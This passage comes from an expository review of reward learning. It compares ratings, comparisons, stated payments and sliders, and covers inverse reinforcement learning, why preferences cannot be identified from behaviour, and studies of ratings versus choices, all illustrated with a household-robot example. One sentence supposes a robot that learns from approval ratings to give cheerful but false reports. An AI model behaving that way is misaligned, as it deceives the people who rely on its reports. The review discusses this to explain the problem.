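The groups also contained different people, who would have disagreed somewhat anyway. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison format by checking one person's answer against the majority of three others, with half a point when only one side called the pair equal. Agreement was 62.7%. Giving the same half points for ties between formats puts agreement between ratings and comparisons at almost the same level, 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the between-format figure pools several people on both sides, which should raise agreement. Still, ordinary disagreement between people could account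 for much of the 60%.

When Bansal and colleagues asked people to rate both responses side by side, the ratings still ordered 58% of pairs differently from the separate ratings. Seeing two responses together may change what people notice, as it did with the dinnerware described earlier, so the switch from numbers to choices is not the only possible cause of the disagreement between ratings and choices.

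The researchers asked some annotators to explain their answers, and found that people gave weight to different qualities when rating than when comparing. They do not establish a general rule about which qualities matter more in each format. Their summary describes people who gave higher ratings to densely written responses but preferred accuracy when comparing. But in an example they discuss at length, people who compared the responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the denser one down. Pairs on which the formats disagreed tended to be close in quality, so a small change in emphasis could reverse the order.

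The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses to new questions, and people judged the selected responses against those from a reference system. When people made comparisons, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

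### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum make the strongest theoretical case for asking how much better an item is. They give a short proof that a training method given only comparisons cannot always choose the model a developer prefers. Suppose model A gives the better response to one *prompt* (a question or instruction from a user) and model B gives the better response to another. Two developers could agree on which response is better in each case but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers A overall and the other prefers B. Their comparisons of the responses would be identical, so the method must choose the same model for both developers and is wrong for one of them.

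The Bradley–Terry model appears to avoid this by inferring the gap between two responses from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Removing an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice would each lead nearly everyone to prefer the corrected response, so the formula gives both improvements a similar size. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the frequency for that pair can't be observed.

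Instead, they asked for *willingness to pay*, the amount of money a person would give to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five people made more than 25,000 such judgements, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. The reward model's task is to make the difference between two predicted rewards match the payment:

L = Σ (r(better response) − r(worse response) − payment)²

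On judgements held back from training, the model trained on payments had a squared error 56% lower than one trained on comparisons alone.

This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the error measures distance from the stated payments. A model trained on payments should predict them better than a model that never saw any. The result shows that the payments contain a learnable pattern that comparisons miss, but that pattern may not be strength of preference, since a model could also learn a habit of naming round sums.

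The payments were also hypothetical. If people overstate every payment by the same factor, dividing each person's answers by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum propose, removes the error. But the trade-offs will be wrong if people exaggerate more for worthy improvements, such as safer medical advice, than for better style.

The method also assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the person who pays it. This is plausible for the few dollars at stake in a chatbot's answer. But suppose an owner would pay $10 to avoid a broken plate and $5,000 to avoid a flood. If the $5,000 must come out of rent money, giving up the last dollar hurts more than giving up the first. The flood is then more than 500 times as bad as the plate.

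Another of their experiments judges the two methods by labellers' overall preferences rather than by payments. Labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts, first prompt by prompt and then as a whole. Across 401 trials, training on payments selected the model that the labeller preferred overall 90% of the time, against 83% for training on comparisons. In the 48 trials where the two methods chose different models, payments selected the preferred model 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. The labellers had already stated a payment for each difference, which may have encouraged them to add up the sums when choosing, but the experiment still directly tests whether the numbers help with trade-offs.

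In full-scale training, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% with comparisons). Payments did better on substance and worse on style, as the researchers intended.

Comparisons can settle trade-offs if people compare the right things. The impossibility proof covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could also ask people whether correcting one medical error is better than improving the style of two other answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models trained on comparisons across prompts did better than those trained within prompts, although another reward model, not people, judged the results. For the household robot, Regan and Boutilier's yes-or-no questions about gambles are also comparisons, and the answers give information about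 how much better one state is than another.

### Asking how much better

In a graded comparison, annotators still see two items side by side, but they also say how strongly they prefer one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected graded comparisons for a dataset that also had ordinary ratings, so they could train reward models on both kinds of judgement about the same responses. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales. They then chose one of the two and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

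Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on a benchmark that requires picking the better of two responses. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on pairwise comparisons scored 91.5. The Bradley–Terry model rose to 92.7 when training gave "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better". Training first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotators' answers.

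Annotators compared each pair of responses just after rating both, so the two kinds of judgement were not independent. Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The researchers also discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, which removed the hardest comparisons. But comparisons did add detail, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

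The trained models differed in what their scores meant, which the benchmark could not measure. The ratings model usually gave scores between 0 and 4, and each score meant the same as it did on the rating form. The best comparison model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which made sense only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The difference matters for a robot that moves between states, because it has to add up the rewards from all of them.

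The weights of 1, 2 and 3 are also a guess about how far apart the grades are. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns the boundaries between grades from the data.

A slider removes the need for grades. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two clips of a robot serving a drink and asked them to move a slider towards the one they preferred. The program treats the slider's position as proportional to the difference in reward, up to a limit. If the owner moves it all the way for a clean kitchen against a flooded one, a gap of 9, they should move it 2/9 of the way for the broken plate against the dirty kitchen, a gap of 2. A plain choice would show only that the second gap is above zero.

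In simulations, the sliders led to better reward functions than a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". The researchers also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, who answered ten questions in each format. Reward functions learned from sliders predicted people's later answers significantly better, but people gave those answers on sliders too. When participants saw the robot's learned behaviour, their satisfaction did not differ significantly between formats. They found choosing slightly easier than using sliders, and did not find sliders significantly more expressive.

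### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the yardstick. A test that uses one format often favours a system trained on that format.

| Study | Yardstick | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | True order | Comparisons |
| Shah and colleagues | True size | Comparisons in two tasks, near tie in one |
| Bansal and colleagues | People's comparisons | Comparisons |
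| Bansal and colleagues | People's ratings | Ratings, narrowly |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Stated payments | Payments |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Choice between whole models | Payments |
| Wang and colleagues | Picking the better response | Ratings over plain comparisons; near tie with weighted ones |
| Wilde and colleagues | Slider answers | Sliders |
| Wilde and colleagues | Satisfaction with the robot | No clear difference |

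Wang and colleagues' result is an exception, since ratings beat plain comparisons on a benchmark made of comparisons. Their five-point scale defined each score in writing, and they combined several annotators' answers. Shah and colleagues' workers, by contrast, had to give answers in miles and frequencies with little to guide them. The quality of the scale can therefore matter as much as the choice between scoring and comparing.

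Standardising ratings matters when they are used to train reward models. Kreutzer and colleagues found that reward models trained on ratings of translations did better than those trained on comparisons, and standardising the ratings had improved agreement between raters. The scores in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks varied widely in size, and a model trained to predict them did poorly.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons, because ratings can be cheaper and easier to collect, while comparisons are better at ordering the top contenders once they are known. This combination suits a robot that has to pick the best of many kitchens, but it is less useful to one deciding whether to run an unreliable dishwasher, because further comparisons of nearly spotless kitchens provide no information about how bad a flood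 would be.

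## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal

Ratings, comparisons and stated payments all depend on people answering questions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts instead from what people do. It relies on the idea that a person's choices show what they prefer, which economists call *revealed preference*.

Supporters of inferring preferences from behaviour point out that choices have consequences. A homeowner loses nothing by carelessly rating a flooded kitchen 4, but has to mop the floor after carelessly running a leaking dishwasher. Choosing also needs no introspection, since a driver can avoid a steep road every morning without knowing how many extra minutes of driving they would accept to avoid it. And data are plentiful because people make choices all day without being asked. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review work on such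 inference in economics and machine learning. The largest application they know of inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16–24%.

Inferred preferences can also predict how people would react to something new. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past records to show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what Danish car owners wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

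Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) add in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that people constantly reveal what they want. Shoes lined up by the front door suggest that somebody wants them there. If an owner rushes to switch a robot off, the robot can infer that what it was about to do was bad.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose a program watches the owner choose each evening between washing by hand, which breaks a plate, and using the old dishwasher, which works half the time and otherwise floods the kitchen. The program knows these odds, assigns 0 to the flooded kitchen and 9 to the clean one, and has to infer v, the value of the kitchen with the broken plate.

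To do this, it needs a model of how choices follow from rewards. The usual one is *noisy-rational* choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people tend to pick the better option but sometimes don't:

P(choice) = exp(β × expected reward of that choice) / (the sum of the same expression over all the options)

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. When choices have later consequences, the expected return replaces the expected reward.

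The program tries different values of v and calculates how probable each one makes the owner's choices. Suppose the owner washes by hand on two evenings and runs the dishwasher on a third, and β is 1. If v is 5, the chance of washing by hand is 1/(1 + exp(−(5 − 4.5))) = 62%, so the probability of the three choices is 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.146. The last column shows how likely each value of v is given these choices, if the three values were equally likely beforehand.

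| Value of the broken plate (v) | Chance of washing by hand | Probability of the three choices | Probability of this value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 0.027 | 11% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.146 | 61% |
| 7 | 92% | 0.065 | 27% |

The inferred value of v depends on β. If the owner washes by hand on 62% of evenings over many months, v is 5 if β = 1, but about 6.5 if β = 0.25. The program also has to know what the owner's options were. If the dishwasher was out of detergent, washing by hand is no evidence about plates. Jeon and colleagues warn that a program can infer the wrong rewards if it is mistaken about the options.

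### Different rewards, same choices

If the program assumes that people always choose the best option, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The noisy-rational formula rules out this reward unless the owner chooses at random, but many other rewards still fit.

Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that always fits perfectly. In the kitchen, this gives −0.48 for washing by hand and −0.97 for running the dishwasher, and the formula turns the difference back into 62%. But these numbers contain no information about plates or floods. If the owner bought a dishwasher that never floods, the logarithms would still predict washing by hand on 62% of evenings. The owner would actually do so on only about 2%, because a clean kitchen is worth 9 and a broken plate 5.

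More generally, a researcher can choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward as follows without affecting behaviour:

new reward(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

The agent receives a bonus for entering each state and loses it on leaving, so the return of every plan from a given starting state changes by the same amount. However, the bonus depends on the odds in the current environment, so two reward functions that produce the same behaviour there can produce different behaviour if the odds change.

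One remedy is to watch people in more than one environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Suppose the owner replaces the old dishwasher with one that works eight times in ten, and then washes by hand on only 10% of evenings. Under the noisy-rational formula, the logarithm of the odds of washing by hand equals β times the difference in expected reward. If C is the value of a clean kitchen and a flood is still 0, this gives

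β(v − 0.5C) = 0.5 and β(v − 0.8C) = −2.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives βC = 9, so βv = 5. The broken plate is worth 5/9 of a clean kitchen, whatever β is. The value of the dirty kitchen is still unknown, because neither option leads to that state.

Another remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the researchers set the reward for quitting at zero and worked out the other rewards from there. The review warns that if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new situations.

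Assuming that rewards depend only on the state, as approval ratings do, can also help. Rawat and Rust report a proof that, under this assumption and when each action's outcome is certain, a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can recover the reward up to an added constant. In an experiment with this method, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. An agent trained to imitate the original behaviour failed completely, but one that used the inferred reward learned to crawl.

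### Different planners, same choices

So far, we have assumed that the program has a correct model of how the owner turns wants into choices. Suppose the owner expects running the old dishwasher to be worth 8.1 instead of 4.5, the same overestimate as in the earlier example. If they still wash by hand on 62% of evenings, and β is 1, a broken plate must be worth about 8.6 to them, not 5.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*. It includes all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. All the pairs in this table produce exactly the same behaviour:

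| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what the owner does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else |
| A realistic account of the owner's reasoning | What the owner wants |
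| The same account, but applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The opposite of what the owner wants |

Watching the owner in more environments cannot settle which pair is right, because the pairs make the same predictions in every situation.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back takes very little extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what the owner wants from its opposite.

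They also argue that the realistic pair is more complex than the first three in the table, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and a realistic account of the owner's mind might turn out to be the shortest description of the owner's behaviour. Even then, the reversed pair would be almost as short.

Opposite desires can also lead a reasonable person to the same action. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

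Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that a program cannot learn a person's biases and rewards at the same time without further assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under this assumption, an owner who forgets to check the dishwasher's filter is probably saving effort rather than trying to cause a flood. The assumption rules out planners that work against the person's own wants, and Tan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem that favouring simple explanations cannot solve.

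### What a statement adds

Assumptions about which parts of behaviour express what a person wants are *normative*, and observation alone cannot establish them. People rely on such assumptions whenever they agree that a friend has acted against their own interests.

In the essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses the natural assumption that people's statements of regret are accurate. If the owner runs the dishwasher, floods the kitchen and says "I shouldn't have done that", the program can treat the choice as a mistake. He then considers extending the assumption to everything people say about what they want.

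Suppose the owner cleans the kitchen every evening. They may be fully rational and want it clean, or they may be fully anti-rational, always choosing the opposite of what they want, and want to avoid a clean kitchen. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely after a thousand evenings, because both predict cleaning every time.

Now the owner says, "I like a clean kitchen." If the program assumes that such statements are right 80% of the time, the statement has a probability of 0.8 under the first explanation and 0.2 under the second. The probability of the first explanation becomes

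(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The odds are now 80 to 20 because the program assumes that such statements are right 80% of the time. If it had assumed 20%, the same words would have given odds of 20 to 80. Watching the owner cannot settle which figure is correct, because measuring how often the statements are right would require already knowing what the owner wants.

An approval rating is also a statement about what someone wants, so using it as a reward involves the normative assumption that higher numbers generally mean greater approval.

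Armstrong objects to relying on people's statements because people lie, mislead and have biases. A researcher might train a program to discount unreliable statements, using examples that people have labelled as lies or half-truths, but those labels are also human statements, so the method still relies on what people say. If different people do the labelling, the program judges one group's statements by the biases of another.

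Armstrong's partial answer is to start with the emotions and stories that people use to explain themselves. He compares three cases in which a buyer offers more money for something. In the first, the buyer has just heard a high but irrelevant number. In the second, the seller has complimented the buyer. In the third, the seller compliments the buyer and the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Most people would call the first a bias, but Armstrong considers the third perfectly rational because the buyer's feelings and reputation are at stake. He proposes training a program to recognise the main emotions and stories before it interprets what people say. He concedes that this still relies on human answers, and that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

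### When mistakes help

A program with the right model of how a person plans can learn more about that person's rewards from their mistakes than from perfect choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people whose true rewards and biases were known.

In one test, a simulated driver had to merge between other cars. The driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned far enough ahead behaved similarly under all four, so their driving revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Among short-sighted drivers, those who valued speed enough went off the road to overtake, while the rest merged. When the program inferring the reward function correctly modelled the most short-sighted drivers, it gave the true function a probability of about 50% (geometric mean). For the drivers who planned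 furthest ahead, the figure was 25%, which is no better than guessing among four candidates.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated tasks. For seven of them, at least one degree of irrationality led to more accurate inferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

These benefits depend on the program modelling the mistake correctly. When it treated people whose mistakes were systematic as noisy-rational, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they did not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Assuming noisy rationality, the program will infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one. In many cases, knowing the type of mistake but not its exact strength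 was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. However, the researchers chose the types themselves, and real people combine many biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered.

### Combining ratings and behaviour

A program does not have to choose between ratings and behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, and translate each option into something the robot might do. When an owner switches the robot off, for instance, they choose "stop here" over "carry on with the plan". If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed, the program can multiply their probabilities:

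P(all the evidence | r) = P(first piece | r) × P(second piece | r) × …

Jeon and colleagues' list of feedback types does not include numeric ratings of states, but the same rule can be applied to them. Suppose the owner also rates the broken plate 4 on the same scale from 0 to 9, and ratings have normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. For each value of v, the program multiplies the probability of the three earlier choices by exp(−(4 − v)²/8), which measures how well v fits the rating.

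| Value of the broken plate (v) | From choices alone | Fit with a rating of 4 | From choices and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.88 | 14% |
| 5 | 61% | 0.88 | 74% |
| 7 | 27% | 0.32 | 12% |

The rating fits 3 and 5 equally well, but the choices strongly favour 5. The rating also makes 7 much less likely, so the rating and the choices together support 5 more than the choices alone did. Ratings can cover states the owner never chooses, such as the dirty kitchen.

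This calculation still needs the right β for the choices and the right error level for the ratings. If the program underestimates the error in one source, it will give that source too much weight. The two sources may also not be independent, in which case multiplying their probabilities could count the same mistake twice. For example, an owner who mistakes a cheap plate for an heirloom will rate its breakage too harshly and also take too many risks with the dishwasher to avoid it.

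In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, when the program knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later. Leike and colleagues argue that an agent that learns only from demonstrations seldom becomes much better than the user. When people judge outcomes instead, the agent can work out for itself which actions lead to good outcomes.

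### Whether either source captures values

Tan and colleagues object that preferences, whether stated or revealed through choices, represent values poorly. A preference shows that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. People construct preferences from reasons and concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty, so a program that learns only the ranking may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject. For example, an owner might give a high rating to a robot's cheerful report that the kitchen is clean because the report is true. If the robot learned from that rating to value cheerfulness, it would also give cheerful reports that were false.

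Tan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may think neither is better, without thinking the two are equally good. A rating form would still require a number for each country, and inverse reinforcement learning would treat whichever country the person chose as probably the better one. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

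According to Tan and colleagues, advocates of reward functions reply that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward. Tan and colleagues answer that this works only if each state includes all the relevant history. For example, a photograph of a clean kitchen doesn't show whether the robot promised to leave the kitchen alone. A designer can add the promise to the state description, but only after realising that it matters.

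Another reply, much of which Tan and colleagues accept, is that reward functions are useful in practice because they are compact. A list of comparisons between every possible course of events would be enormous and offer little guidance in a situation that wasn't on it. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping separate scores for separate values, and leaving some options unranked when a person cannot trade one value against another. For example, an owner could rate a kitchen separately for cleanliness and privacy. But if the only way to clean under the bed is to move the owner's diary, the robot still has to choose whether to clean there, leave the dust or ask.

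Tan and colleagues still consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Most robot owners could probably say how many broken plates they would accept to avoid a flood, but they might have no answer if asked how much privacy they would give up for a cleaner house.

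## Whether ratings agree with choices

Suppose the owner's ratings again give 5 for washing by hand, which breaks a plate, and 4.5 for using the old dishwasher, but the owner runs the dishwasher every evening. The rating of the broken plate may be slightly too high. The choice may be a mistake, perhaps because the owner wrongly thinks the dishwasher works nine times in ten. Or the ratings and the choice may both be right, because the ratings cover only the kitchen, while the choice also reflects how much the owner hates washing up. To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could ask for the rating again, tell the owner the true odds, or ask for a rating of the whole evening, including the washing-up.

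Researchers have made similar comparisons for health, careers, homes and social media. Some of the choices were real and others were hypothetical.

### Imaginary illnesses

The choices in health research are nearly always hypothetical. In the standard gamble, people say what risk they would accept to escape an illness described on a card, and in the time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up, but nobody has to go through with the trade. Parkin and Devlin use this point to defend the visual analogue scale, which critics say cannot show what a person would sacrifice because marking a line involves no choice. They reply that people merely state their preferences in the other two methods too. They add that placing several illnesses on one line does involve trade-offs, since someone who puts moderate pain below some difficulty with everyday activities has judged which matters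 more.

Researchers also disagree about what to conclude when ratings and gambles give different values. Economists often take the difference as evidence that gambles capture attitudes to risk and ratings do not. But the questions differ in other ways too. For instance, a rating task may ask people to imagine being dead, whereas a gamble may make them think about dying.

Their argument about public spending depends on large numbers of people. If 1,000 patients take a treatment with a 10% chance of a bad outcome, about 100 of them will have one. The planner can therefore predict the overall mix of good and bad results fairly well, even though each patient's result is uncertain. A company that sets the defaults for a million robots is in the planner's position, but an individual owner is not.

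Many researchers believed that rating scales give lower values than the other two methods. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, in *Health utility bias*, tested this by combining 27 studies in which the same people valued the same hypothetical states in more than one way. They reasoned that context effects raise ratings in some studies and lower them in others, so they should largely cancel. The known biases in the standard gamble mostly raise its values, so they should remain. The researchers measured each gap as an effect size:

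d = (mean rating − mean value from the other method) / (standard deviation of the individual differences)

| Rating scale compared with | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| Standard gamble | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.19 |
| Standard gamble, corrected for distorted odds | −0.09 | −0.13 to −0.05 |
| Standard gamble, corrected for distorted odds, loss aversion and framing | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

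Ratings were lower than gamble values but not detectably different from time trade-off values. The gap between ratings and gamble values disappeared once the researchers corrected for people's tendency to give stated odds the wrong weight and for *loss aversion*, which is minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Doctor and colleagues conclude that the gambles were biased.

For a robot, this conclusion depends on whether the owner's caution is an error. The correction turns a gamble value of 0.56 into 0.325, so an owner who insisted on a dishwasher that works at least 56% of the time would get a robot that accepts one that works about 33% of the time. This could be an improvement if the owner had misjudged the odds, but it removes a real preference if the owner minds floods as much as the original answer implied. The match with ratings can't show which is true, because ratings leave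 out attitude to risk and should match a gamble value with that attitude removed in either case.

Two methods can also produce the same average while assigning different values to individual states. Suppose a time trade-off gives a mild illness 0.9 and a severe one 0.1, while ratings give them 0.8 and 0.2. Both methods average 0.5, but the gap between the illnesses is 0.8 by time trade-off and 0.6 by rating. Doctor and colleagues averaged over the states within each study, so their analysis could miss such differences.

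Dolan and Sutton, in *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble*, found this pattern among members of the public. When interviewers used boards and cards, time trade-off values were higher than ratings for mild states and lower for severe ones, while standard gamble values were close to the ratings over a wide range. When people filled in a booklet instead, both methods gave higher values than the ratings, especially for severe states. Switching from boards to a booklet made more difference than switching from standard gamble to time trade-off, so part of the apparent conflict between ratings and choices comes from how the choice is presented.

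Agreement is much weaker within one person's answers. Doctor and colleagues cite two studies in which the correlation between a person's ratings and their time trade-off values averaged 0.23 and 0.25. For the standard gamble, the figures were 0.22 and 0.16. They warn against treating the methods as interchangeable within a single study. Their analysis therefore gives little reason to trust one owner's ratings. It gives no reason to trust ratings of states that the owner would avoid at almost any cost, because it excluded states that people considered worse than death.

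### Choosing a hospital

Researchers can compare ratings with a real choice that American medical students make. In their final year, students rank the hospital training programmes, or residencies, that interviewed them, and a computer matches them to places. The system gives students a reason to rank honestly, and they think hard about their rankings because a residency lasts three to seven years.

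*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin et al., 2014) reports a survey of 561 students, taken soon after they had submitted their programme rankings and before they knew the results. The students reported their top four programmes and, for each one, rated from 1 to 100 how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where the programme would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They were rating states they had not yet lived in.

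| Rating | Preferred programme rated higher | Tie | Preferred programme rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Life satisfaction | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Happiness on a typical day | 52% | 27% | 21% |

With ties excluded, ladder ratings agreed with the choice in 80% of pairs and happiness ratings in 71%. The students may have adjusted their ratings to fit the rankings they had just reported, so Benjamin treats these figures as upper limits.

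The ratings and rankings agreed less well on the trade-offs between features. Students also rated nine features of each programme, and the researchers worked out how much weight each feature had in the rankings and in each kind of rating. This table scales the nine weights in each column so that their average size is 1.

| Feature | Choice | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
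| Prestige | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Appeal to partner | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Location | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

In students' choices, a point of prestige counted for more than a point of social life, but in their ladder ratings it counted for only about a quarter as much. Across the nine features, the weights from the ladder ratings differed from those in the choices by a median of 63%, and the weights from the happiness ratings differed by a median of 99%.

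Ratings can agree with choices on many pairs of states even when the two weight features differently, because many pairs involve no hard trade-off. Suppose kitchens are scored from 0 to 10 for cleanliness and quiet, and the owner's choices give cleanliness double weight while their ratings give quiet double weight. A kitchen with 8 for cleanliness and 7 for quiet beats one with 5 and 4 under either weighting. But between a clean, noisy kitchen (9 and 3) and a dirtier, quieter one (5 and 8), the choices favour the first by 21 to 18 and the ratings favour the second by 21 to 15.

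In the residency data, one programme was at least as good as the other on every feature in 16% of pairs, and good features tended to go together. Leaving out ties, the ladder agreed with choice 78% of the time for students' first and second programmes and 90% for their first and fourth. A robot that searches many possible kitchens for the highest predicted rating is more likely to choose badly than these figures suggest, because it will keep giving up cleanliness for quiet wherever doing so raises the predicted rating.

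Wrong forecasts of happiness cannot explain the difference, because students made their choices and ratings with nearly the same information. Random error in the ratings is also an unlikely cause, since a statistical method less sensitive to it gave similar weights. Mistaken or tactical rankings do not explain it either. Although 17% of students said their submitted list was not their true order of preference, most of them gave reasons other than tactics or a mistake, and many mentioned family or location. Using their true order instead did not change the conclusion.

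The remaining explanation is that the ratings covered only part of what the students wanted. A residency is a hard few years whose benefits come later, so Benjamin also asked how happy students expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. Even when all four happiness ratings were weighted to best predict the choices, they implied very different trade-offs from the choices themselves. The programme's appeal to a student's partner predicted the choice about as well as life satisfaction did.

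None of the three questions asked for approval. An owner may be happier in a quiet kitchen but still want the children to practise the piano there. An approval rating could take the children into account, whereas a rating of the owner's own happiness probably would not. The ladder, which asks for an overall judgement, came closest to the choices, but it still gave prestige less than a third of the weight it had in the rankings.

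### Happier with one, choosing the other

An earlier survey by the same four economists covered more situations, but all the choices were hypothetical. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) questioned 2,699 people, including patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults and students at Cornell University. The 13 scenarios ranged from choosing a piece of fruit to choosing a career. Most people said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

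People's choices matched their predictions of which option would make them happier 83% of the time on average. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 and allowed six. Among the waiting-room patients, 12% would have chosen the better-paid job while expecting to be happier in the other, and only 1% did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being.

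Students' choices conflicted most often with their expected happiness when they chose between a career that interested them and a more practical one. Among those who expected a difference in happiness, 35% chose the practical career even though they expected the interesting one to make them happier. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers conflicted, in no consistent direction. If random error explained the conflicts in the other scenarios, they should have gone in both directions too.

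Christopher Hsee, who ran the dinnerware experiment described earlier, interprets such conflicts as bad choices. He thinks people give too much weight to things that seem rational to care about, such as the size of a payment, and too little to how they will feel. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about their conflicting answers, only 7% called them a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret such a choice. Many said they were giving up some happiness for their family and friends or for long-term success.

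Weak self-control is another possible explanation. In 28% of cases, people did not expect to make the choice they would want themselves to make. But when the researchers left those cases out, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped to predict choices. These factors also remained significant after the researchers corrected for random error using data from 230 students who took the survey twice. The evidence therefore suggests that people knowingly chose things other than their own happiness, although it relies on their own account of why they chose.

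The 83% figure does not apply directly to ratings of single states. People said which of two options would make them happier, without having to rate either one on a scale. Separate ratings would also reflect differences in how people use the numbers, and would probably produce more ties.

### Leaving a job, a partner or a home

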